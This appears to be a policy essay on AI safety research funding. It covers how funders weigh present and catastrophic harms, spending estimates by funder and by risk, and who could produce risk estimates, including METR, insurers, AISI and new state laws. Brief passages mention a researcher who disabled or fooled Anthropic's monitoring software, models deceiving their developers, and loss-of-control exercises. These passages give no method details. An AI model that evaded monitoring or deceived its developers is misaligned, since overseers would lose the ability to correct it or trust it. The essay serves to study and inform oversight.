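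The fourth premise matters most for a budget because it would let funders wait. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) doubt that checkpoints would help much once a superintelligence existed, because it could outplan and manipulate the people trying to stop it. Even an earlier checkpoint is useful only if it leaves enough time for research. If a defense takes ten years to develop and the warning comes three years before the danger, a defense funded only after the warning will be ready seven years too late.

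In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), a consensus paper first posted in 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that large technology companies and public funders should start early and devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They think AI could outperform humans in many critical fields within this decade or the next. They expect safety problems to need dedicated research, because training bigger models is unlikely to solve them, and some may require breakthroughs. They estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, and they argue that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon.

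Because research takes time to reduce a harm, the largest harm today isn't always the best one to fund research on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one harm costs $100 million a year and stays level, while another costs $20 million this year and grows by 50 percent annually. Research on either takes three years and then prevents a tenth of the harm for five years. It would avert $50 million of the level harm and $89 million of the growing one. If growth were 20 percent a year, research on the growing harm would avert only $26 million, and research on the level harm would be better. The choice therefore depends on a growth forecast, which can't be made from incident counts alone.

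This supports spending before a harm is large, but it does not show that the right share is a third of AI research budgets rather than a tenth. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate how much risk each additional dollar would remove. The rush into Alzheimer's research suggests that money can arrive faster than a field can produce good projects, so a large increase would probably work better in stages.

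Bengio and colleagues argue against choosing between present and future harms because the two often have similar causes and solutions. Better ways to detect a misbehaving agent, for instance, would help with both. But some research helps with only one. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic content from training data, which might reduce present harms but do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

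How people define a field can also determine how its budget is spent before anyone compares projects. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a research community that counts only future catastrophes as safety issues. That community would automatically rank work on present or milder harms lower, even if it prevented more harm per dollar.

### The case for resilience

Kapoor and colleagues start from different premises. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits how much protection any one developer's safeguards can provide. They also expect people and organizations to change more slowly than AI does, and they expect this to limit how quickly AI affects society. They therefore favor many kinds of defense, including alignment, and call resilience the most neglected. Resilience means society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by fixing software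 flaws quickly or keeping backups.

The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 support the case for funding resilience. Safeguards on commercial models could not have stopped the attackers who used open models, but ordinary security practice could have stopped most of them. Resilience also suits a funder who is unsure how soon more dangerous systems will arrive, because it reduces harm from present systems too.

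Kapoor and colleagues claim that resilience is the most neglected defense, but this is harder to judge because they give no spending figures. They made the claim while launching a nonprofit that will study resilience. Companies already spend heavily on cybersecurity, so the answer depends on what counts as spending on resilience. There may also be much less money for helping a small hospital or town use known protections than for inventing new ones. Bengio and colleagues include resilience in their research agenda, but they warn that more capable AI will eventually get around defenses made by humans. Their warning is a reason to fund other research as well, though it doesn't reduce the value of preventing attacks until then.

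### Whether concern about extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics say talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated AI's dangers and benefits, including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were and how much impact they would have.

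The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, which rose slightly in the first experiment. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where the expected impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, expected impact rose by an estimated 0.11 points. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

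This is fairly good evidence that alarming headlines don't make the public forget present harms, at least right after people read them. It is weaker evidence about budgets, because participants could rate every danger highly, while a funder can't spend the same dollar on two problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

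*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk had the least. If public pressure determined research budgets, it would probably favor present harms. But a few wealthy donors or officials can direct a lot of money without public pressure.

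Swoboda and colleagues looked for distraction in politics and business. The argument they examine has two premises:

1. Talk of extinction increases investment and hype, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and politicians toward the future.
2. These effects distract from present harms.

The researchers found little evidence that talk of extinction causes these effects, and they argue that attention to one risk can increase attention to others. In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They also cite continued funding for AI ethics organizations. (One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.) Their examples show that work on present harms has continued,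 but not how much more there would have been without worries about extinction.

NIH funding shows why it is hard to tell whether money for one problem comes at the expense of others. Between 2008 and 2019, funding for the diseases in Ballreich and colleagues' study grew by about $2.2 billion after inflation. Alzheimer's and other dementias received $1.9 billion of the increase, while funding for all the other diseases combined rose by only 1.4 percent. Alzheimer's crowded out the other diseases if Congress would otherwise have spent the money on them, but not if it approved the money only because it was for Alzheimer's. For AI, researchers could track each funder's grants over several years and check whether funders that increased spending on future catastrophes cut spending on present harms, compared with similar funders that had no such increase.

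### What preventing a catastrophe is worth

Economists have also tried to calculate how much a society should spend on preventing catastrophes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies governments spending much more on prevention than they do now. Their argument does not depend on giving great weight to future generations, an approach many voters might reject.

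*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares AI risk with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its annual output to address a roughly 0.3 percent risk of death. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so Jones argues that a similar effort could be worthwhile. In most of the scenarios he modeled, it was justified to spend at least 1 percent of output a year (roughly $300 billion for the United States), even when he placed no value on future generations.

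These calculations use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people will pay to reduce small risks of death. A typical American figure is about $10 million, so reducing one person's risk by 1 in 10,000 is worth about $1,000. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans, LEAP's forecasts would imply that each person's risk of dying in one by 2030 is 0.008 percent with slow AI progress and 0.1 percent with rapid progress. Eliminating this risk would be worth $800 to $10,000 per American, or $272 billion to $3.4 trillion in total.

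The method is less reliable for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. It relies on what people would pay to avoid small risks to themselves, which may not show how much they would pay to prevent the collapse of their society. The total also leaves out deaths in other countries, and including them would greatly increase it.

Even so, the larger uncertainty for a research funder is how much of the risk its money would remove. At the lower total, a program would be worth $272 million to Americans if it removed a thousandth of the risk, but only $272,000 if it removed a millionth. Jones's result also depends on how well the spending works. A very large estimate of the harm therefore can't justify a grant without some evidence that the research would reduce the harm.

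## What is spent on AI safety research now

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the whole field of AI safety spent about $9 million in 2017. By 2025 philanthropists alone were giving about $500 million a year, and they expected to commit more than three times as much in 2026. The UK government adds tens of millions of pounds a year, and AI companies spend an unknown amount on in-house safety research.

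### Philanthropic funders

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025.

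*AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 compilation, lists figures for ten other funders, many of them guesses based on public information. The table uses Coefficient Giving's own figures and takes the rest from the bulletin.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Twice the growth in its published total from January to June |
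| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A guess based on its first $130 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | The middle of its planned range |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | A guess |

Adding the five smaller funders brings the total to about $505 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 percent of the 2025 total, so its view of which risks matter largely determines what the field works on. The 2026 total is much less certain. Longview's figure, for example, assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, and a few large gifts could make that assumption badly wrong.

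If the total did more than triple, AI safety is less neglected than it was. If each doubling of spending also prevents the same share of the harm, as in the invented example of the larger and smaller problems, the next million dollars would prevent less than a third as much harm as it would have a year earlier.

### Governments and companies

The UK's 2025 Spending Review gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. If that covers four years, it is £60 million a year, and much of it pays for AISI's own staff and testing. AISI also leads the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project started in July 2025 with more than £15 million. It reached £27 million after OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.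 OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

The bulletin lists no government funders, so British, American and EU public grants would all be additional to its totals.

Companies have pooled much smaller sums. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million that began in late 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists contributed to it.

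Spending on safety research inside the companies may be much larger. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* argues that companies like OpenAI are uniquely placed to do work that requires access to the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. It gives no budget for that work, and other developers don't appear to publish one either. As a hypothetical example, 500 safety researchers at $1 million each, including computing, would cost $500 million, about as much as all the philanthropic grants of 2025. Some of their work would also make products more useful, so even the companies might struggle to say how much they spend on safety.

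### Why the totals differ

Estimates of spending on AI safety research depend heavily on what counts as safety research. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, according to a New York Times story that appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Slashdot bulletin counts none of that as AI safety. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor expected the foundation to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on disease research, jobs and community programs as well as AI risks.

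The OpenAI Foundation's 2026 grants include more than $125 million for health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million for 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). In mid-2026, Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* put the foundation's grants for AI resilience at just over $130 million. These grants also cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the money goes to research on the models themselves. Someone compiling spending figures could therefore put the foundation's safety spending at $1 billion or at well under $130 million, depending on what they count.

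OpenAI, the company, has made a $1 billion pledge that is easy to confuse with the foundation's. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes it as subsidized access to OpenAI's own security tools. It also includes training and technical help for organizations that run essential US services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The pledge may well prevent attacks, but it isn't a research grant, and its dollar value depends on the prices OpenAI sets. Including it would raise the 2026 total by more than half.

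Commitments can also overstate a year's spending, especially when budgets are growing fast. Coefficient Giving counts money when it commits it, often for several years. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These commitments total more than $138 million but average about $58 million a year. If Coefficient Giving paid half of every grant in the year of the commitment and half in the next, it would pay out about $260 million in 2025 and $675 million in 2026, compared with the $351 million and $1 billion it reports as commitments. The OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months but had paid out only several hundred million dollars by December 2026, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

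People who compile spending totals can also count the same money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to one research organization from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Adding that $30 million to the funders' own totals would double-count it. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes funding for four Canadian projects within the Alignment Project, so that $1 million may already be part of the £27 million.

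Even a funder's own figures can be ambiguous. AISI described the £27 million as the total available, with another round of applications to follow, but The Alignment Project's website lists more than £27 million as awarded in the first round. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is $400 million, which is $49 million more than the funder's own figure. The two figures may include different grants, because the bulletin added up published grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, while the funder's figure covers technical safety, security and building up the field.

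### Spending by risk

Funders rarely divide their spending by risk, so only a partial breakdown is possible. The largest clearly labeled sums are for research on misalignment. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization. That and the Redwood grant total more than $230 million. The Alignment Project accounts for another £27 million.

Biological risk comes next. Coefficient Giving reports $65 million for biosecurity in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 through about the end of August. These totals probably include work on epidemics that have nothing to do with AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies 7 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, about $2.4 million, as biosecurity and 86 percent as AI. It does not divide the AI grants by type of risk.

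The amounts for research on harms to users and society are much smaller. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* announced $2 million in November 2026. ASU's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving set aside $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in total, for protecting infrastructure and services such as finance and healthcare.

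None of these funders has a separate budget for fraud or discrimination. In a letter to Parliament, Kyle (2025), then the UK technology secretary, named fraud among the crimes that AISI would focus on but did not give a budget for it.

The table compares these amounts with the Delphi study's ranking of risks by average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Severity in the Delphi study | Funding with a clear label |
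|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | None |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | None |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | Over $150 million for biosecurity in 2026; an unknown part of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | None |
| False information | 3.44 | None |
| Misalignment | Not in the top five by name | Over $230 million in two grants, plus £27 million |

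"None" means that no funder here reports a separate sum, though the research may still exist. Tests for dangerous capabilities are a large part of AI safety work, but funders include them in general grants. Coefficient Giving has a policy team in Washington, whose grants may well address competition and the centralization of power. Banks pay for research on fraud, and universities study discrimination, usually without calling the work AI safety. The comparison is most useful for finding gaps that a funder should be able to explain, such as the lack of any labeled budget for false information.

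Such a gap doesn't prove that money is going to the wrong place, since severity alone doesn't show where research would help most. The table also combines different time horizons. The experts rated harm up to 2030, while much alignment research prepares for later systems. AISI started the Alignment Project because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

### How funders choose

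The OpenAI Foundation comes closest to choosing what to fund by present-day risk. Zaremba says it picked its four areas for their "large, near-term risks and immediate impact", but doesn't estimate how large the risks are or how much harm the grants might prevent.

Coefficient Giving looks for important and neglected problems. It has sped up its grants mainly because it thinks AI could transform society within a few years, although it considers most of its work worthwhile even if that takes longer. One team plans for that short timescale, while the others spread their grants across different possible timescales. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and a $10 million grant to bring mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation. Approvals this quick leave little time to commission a risk estimate for each grant, though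 staff could consult an existing one.

The Alignment Project judged more than 800 applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, then funded 60. These criteria help it choose between alignment projects, but not decide whether alignment research deserves the money more than research on AI-enabled fraud. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses expert panels to assess applications. Its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, has priorities that include restrictions on AI, such as off-switches and certification of data centers.

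Founders Pledge justified a $100,000 grant to a British policy group by arguing that other countries could copy the UK's safety institutions if those institutions survive the current political climate. An estimate of present-day harm would hardly affect that argument, which depends on how likely the group is to succeed and how many countries would follow.

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, cites a count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI and gives its own estimate of a few thousand working on the most important risks from advanced AI. The World Health Organization, by comparison, employs more than 8,000 people. The piece also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The headcounts measure how neglected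 the work is, and the survey concerns future systems, so neither estimates present-day risk.

None of these funders cites the probability or annual cost of a present-day risk to explain its choices. They may make such estimates privately, and a grant can be good without one. But outsiders can't tell whether a funder that favors misalignment research over fraud research thinks misalignment is more dangerous now, expects it to become more dangerous, or thinks research on it will achieve more.

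How much funders can spend on AI safety research depends heavily on how well AI companies do financially. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan points out that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then rise and fall with their valuations. If share prices fell while incidents increased, funders would have less to spend when they most needed it.

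Money may not be the main limit on AI safety research for now. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people can find and check projects for them. The article is partly a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving, which also says staff time is its main constraint. Overworked grantmakers may favor fields they already know, even if a less familiar risk causes more harm.

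## Who should produce risk estimates and who should pay for them

Hardly anyone can tell a grantmaker whether AI-enabled fraud, misaligned agents or dependence on chatbots does the most harm. Developers test their own models, and auditors check whether developers keep their promises, but both look at one product or company at a time. Strategic risk analysis instead means comparing risks across systems, causes and years to decide where effort should go.

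### What product testing leaves out

Suppose that 1,000 companies each use an AI agent with a 1 percent chance per year of a fault that costs its user $1 million (these numbers are invented). A tester who examined any one agent would report an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If the agents fail independently, about ten companies lose money each year, and the total loss is almost always between $3 million and $20 million. But if all the agents run on the same underlying model and the fault is in that model, there is a 1 percent chance each year that the companies together lose $1 billion, and otherwise they lose nothing. The average loss is the same in both cases, and a tester who examined only one agent couldn't tell which case applied. Trout and colleagues, in their report on insuring AI, estimate that over 80 percent of deployments depend on just three model providers.

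An organization estimating these risks would need access to data that companies keep private, and staff with the technical skill to interpret it. It would also need independence from anyone who gains from a high or low estimate, and steady funding to repeat the estimates, because a single report can't show a trend.

Such work tends to go unfunded because it benefits many organizations a little but none enough to pay for it alone. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, made this argument in an earlier proposal for a scenario analysis group. A small team would choose changes that might happen within about five years, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that transforms the politics of AI. The team would work out how organizations concerned with extreme AI risk should respond, and run exercises with their leaders.

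A pilot in which two people studied one scenario for a month would have cost about $16,000 in salaries. At that price, recruiting is a bigger obstacle than funding. According to the proposal, anyone able to run the group well would have good offers elsewhere, and busy leaders might not take part. Rethink Priorities offered the idea to whoever wanted it, without strongly recommending it. A related plan for a reserve team that would respond to emergencies sought a founder in 2022 but never started. Other organizations do parts of the work. RAND, a policy research institute, has run exercises on losing control of AI, and METR assesses several companies at once.

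### Developers and nonprofit assessors

Developers have the best access to data, highly skilled staff and, while investors remain keen, plenty of money. But they lack independence, and each reports only on itself. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will forbid them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The fines apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They are at most $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue, and $3 million for later ones. The law also exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that rates its risk as "low" on thin evidence is unlikely to be fined.

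METR is more independent. It relies mostly on donations and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use a large amount of free access to the companies' models.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026, including a regular assessment of whether the whole industry poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of AI. The total, about $15 million, is roughly 0.8 percent of the $1.8 billion that the largest philanthropic funders were expected to commit to AI safety that year. If analysis at that cost made the rest of the money 1 percent more effective, the gain would be worth about $18 million, which is more than the analysis cost.

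METR's weakness is that it has no right to the data it needs, so it let the four companies in its early 2026 assessment redact information or quietly withdraw. It still had more control over the final text than under some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval. The access was valuable because it revealed a problem that an outsider could not have discovered. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But an assessor whose access depends on goodwill has a reason to avoid offending the companies, and METR has said it does not claim to audit them or provide meaningful oversight.

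METR has technical skill, but keeping it is expensive because, as Barnes explains in *Quick takes*, METR has to compete with the developers for staff. Its scope is also narrow, because it studies loss of control and not fraud, discrimination or dependence. Extending that scope to strategic analysis could create a new conflict of interest. METR's supporters include Longview Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also pay for much of the research that the analysis would rank. METR would find it awkward to report that its donors were spending too much on misalignment.

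### Insurers

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, which gives them a reason to be accurate that developers and donors lack. Anyone who knows an insurer's price and margin can also work out the claims it expects to pay. For example, an insurer that charges $100,000 a year for a policy and keeps 30 percent for costs and profit expects to pay about $70,000 a year in claims.

Most AI risk has no such price. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" coverage, meaning it came from policies that cover AI risks without mentioning AI. A company that lets an agent make payments may therefore pay the same premium as one that does not.

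Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 insurers that applied to do so in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80 percent of these requests by April. Exclusions remove the ambiguity, but an insurer that pays no AI claims learns very little about AI losses. Some specialist policies explicitly cover AI, with limits of up to about $50 million. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle one lawsuit.

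Past losses are a poor guide to future ones because AI systems change so fast. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Claims take time to arrive and settle, so an insurer might have to price a 2027 policy using claims from 2025. At that rate, task length would double six times in those two years, so the claims would come from agents that could handle tasks only one sixty-fourth as long as those the 2027 agents could handle.

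Insurers also struggle to see how their customers use AI. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, describes a report on this problem by the analytics firm CyberCube. An outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for. Questionnaires can supply some of this information, but CyberCube expects even honest answers to be incomplete and soon out of date.

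Nuclear insurers had very little data when they estimated that serious accidents would happen about once per 400 reactor-years. A government report of the time put the rate at once per 20,000 reactor-years. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that the insurers' estimate was correct to within an order of magnitude and the government's was not. The insurers employed engineers who inspected the plants. AI insurers could also use tests and inspections where they lack useful claims records, but they would have to repeat them far more often.

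Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database of incidents and near misses that combines public reports with claims and policyholders' private records. They also want an industry research body to study failures that spread among many AI agents. They expect that at most fifty people worldwide work full-time on how groups of agents fail.

Other fields offer precedents for who produces and pays for work of this kind. In 1894 property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. It wrote safety standards and tested products against them, and insurers and retailers came to expect its mark. In aviation, NASA runs a confidential system for reporting mistakes and near misses. Anesthesiologists and their insurers pooled malpractice claims to find out which practices to change. Anesthesia deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in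 the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better drugs and equipment probably account for some of the decline.

Underwriters Laboratories is mainly a precedent for product testing. A laboratory can certify toasters without deciding whether toasters or wiring deserve more research. The anesthesia project is closer to strategic analysis because it used evidence from many hospitals to decide what to fix.

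Even a well-organized insurance industry would estimate only part of the harm from AI. Insurers have little interest in diffuse social harms that nobody can sue over. Trout and colleagues think insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse, and they expect private markets to offer almost no cover for disasters above about $50 billion. Insurers have also tended to keep their data private for competitive advantage, and some have helped clients hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. Trout and two co-authors also have a stake in the proposal, because they work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

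### Governments and international bodies

The UK's AISI does better than METR on funding and about as well on skill. It has its own testers, a public budget and access to some models before release. It still depends on developers for that access, and OpenAI contributes to its Alignment Project. AISI also helps to fund METR, so the two are not fully independent sources of advice. Public funding also brings pressures, since ministers who want to attract AI investment may prefer a low estimate and security agencies may prefer a high one.

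AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal standards agency NIST and tests models for dangerous capabilities. Trout and colleagues suggest that CAISI also run a voluntary, anonymous incident database, and CSIS wants a similar one at NIST. CSIS considers this the cheapest of its four main recommendations and the one the others depend on, because insurers can't set prices without data on losses. CAISI has the advantage of not being a regulator, since people report their mistakes more readily to an agency that can't punish them. That is also a good reason for NASA to run aviation's reporting system instead of the agency that regulates airlines.

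A more unusual idea is to make insurers estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) takes this idea from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Congress created the program after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to share the cost of very large attacks between insurers and the government. Every year the Treasury publishes a detailed scenario and requires insurers to estimate the losses it would cause.

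In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a fuel-laden cargo plane over several data centers in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider at about the same time. The instructions include the coordinates of the crash and the assumption that cloud service returns within a week. Insurers divide their estimated losses into categories, such as the amounts they and the government would each pay. An outside contractor then combines and anonymizes the figures for the Treasury. In one modeled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

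Carpenter and colleagues want the government to set up the same exercise for AI catastrophes. It would use insurers' existing actuaries and reach most of the industry. More than 700 insurers took part in the terrorism exercise in 2017, by one estimate, compared with 57 firms in a 2023 exercise at the Lloyd's insurance market. The terrorism program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, not counting insurers' staff time.

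A funder needs to know both the size of a loss and its probability, but the exercise would supply only the size, because insurers are told to assume that the attack happens. A loss of $240 billion adds $240 million a year to expected harm if its annual probability is 1 in 1,000, but only $2.4 million if it is 1 in 100,000. A forecasting group could estimate the probability, but it would have to consider a whole class of similar events, because a scenario that specifies coordinates has almost no chance of happening exactly as written.

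The spread of AI exclusions could also distort insurers' answers. If insurers counted only what their own policies would pay, their estimate for an AI disaster would fall as they excluded AI from more policies, even though the damage would be the same. The Treasury would have to ask about uninsured losses too. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe, unlike most terrorist attacks, could be global and set off other catastrophes. But they argue that much of the damage would resemble damage insurers already know how to estimate, and that terrorism seemed impossible to insure in 2001.

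International bodies can reach more countries than any national institute, but they have the weakest access to data. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, summarizes published research for governments. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts in 2025 to do similar work each year. Companies don't have to share their logs with either one, and a summary of published work will usually lag behind the newest models. International bodies could still help by agreeing on definitions, so that incident counts from different countries could be added together.

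### What the new rules will supply

Several new rules will give governments information that companies have so far disclosed only when they chose to.

| Rule | What companies must do | Timing | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days; in force since January 2026 | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 | A state office, which will publish anonymized totals from 2028 |
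| Illinois's SB 315 | Hire an outside auditor every year | From January 2028 | State officials and the public, with redactions |
| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents involving high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Varies | Mostly regulators |
| White House agreement with six companies | Hire outside auditors | By December 31, 2026 | Not yet clear |

The state laws on incidents cover only the most extreme harms. New York and California both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even if a single incident had caused all $893 million of the AI-related fraud reported to the FBI in 2025, it would not have reached the threshold for damage.

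New York also counts deaths or injuries resulting from a stolen model or loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The intrusions during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests probably would not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the models did not try to hide their actions. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot probably would not qualify either. The office could therefore receive no reports for a year and learn almost nothing about the more common harms.

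New York's rules on internal use are more promising. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. This would cover models the public can't use, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The summaries are confidential, but the office may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models in its annual report, so it could publish its own risk estimate there.

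The Illinois audits will reveal less about risk than their name suggests. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. Each developer writes its own framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily. Auditors will get unredacted versions of the material that developers publish, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. But the state has no explicit right to see an unredacted audit report. California and New York require even less. They only make developers describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

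The White House agreement covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies may therefore choose auditors before they know exactly what standards the auditors will apply. Good auditors may also be hard to identify. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 firms that offer AI assurance in the UK, few if any of which are nationally accredited.

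### The missing exposure data

The largest remaining gap is in data on exposure. New York's incident form has fields for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use, but not for how many people used the model or how many tasks it performed. Without those figures, the office can't calculate an incident rate from its reports.

Aviation's reporting system has no such figures either, but airlines' flights are easy to count from other sources. Most comparable figures for AI exist only in the companies' logs. A useful quarterly return could be short:

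- conversations with the public, and tasks performed by agents
- the share of agent tasks with access to the internet, passwords or payments
- the share that were internal work, routine tests or deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior
- the number of tasks that monitoring systems flagged, and how many of those affected outsiders

Developers would object that competitors could learn from these numbers. The terrorism program handles this by combining insurers' answers, but that works less well for AI. A total from 700 insurers hides each one's figure. If only two developers report, each can find the other's number by subtracting its own from the total. A regulator could publish rates or rounded totals after a delay, and let approved researchers see the details.

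Reports from developers will also miss most use of open models, which people can run on their own computers. Attackers used such models in the autumn of 2026. Decoy servers and surveys of users could roughly measure this use. None of the rules will supply a baseline either, so researchers will still need experiments.

### Who should pay

Each way of paying for risk analysis gives someone a reason to want a particular answer.

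| Source of money | Example | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the company under assessment | Illinois audits | The auditor wants the company to hire it again |
| Donations | METR | Donors already favor certain risks |
| Public budget | AISI | The government may want a high or a low estimate |
| Insurance premiums | The proposed industry research body | Insurers care mainly about harms they might have to pay for |
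| Levy on developers | New York's new office | Developers may lobby to shrink it, and the office gains from finding risks |

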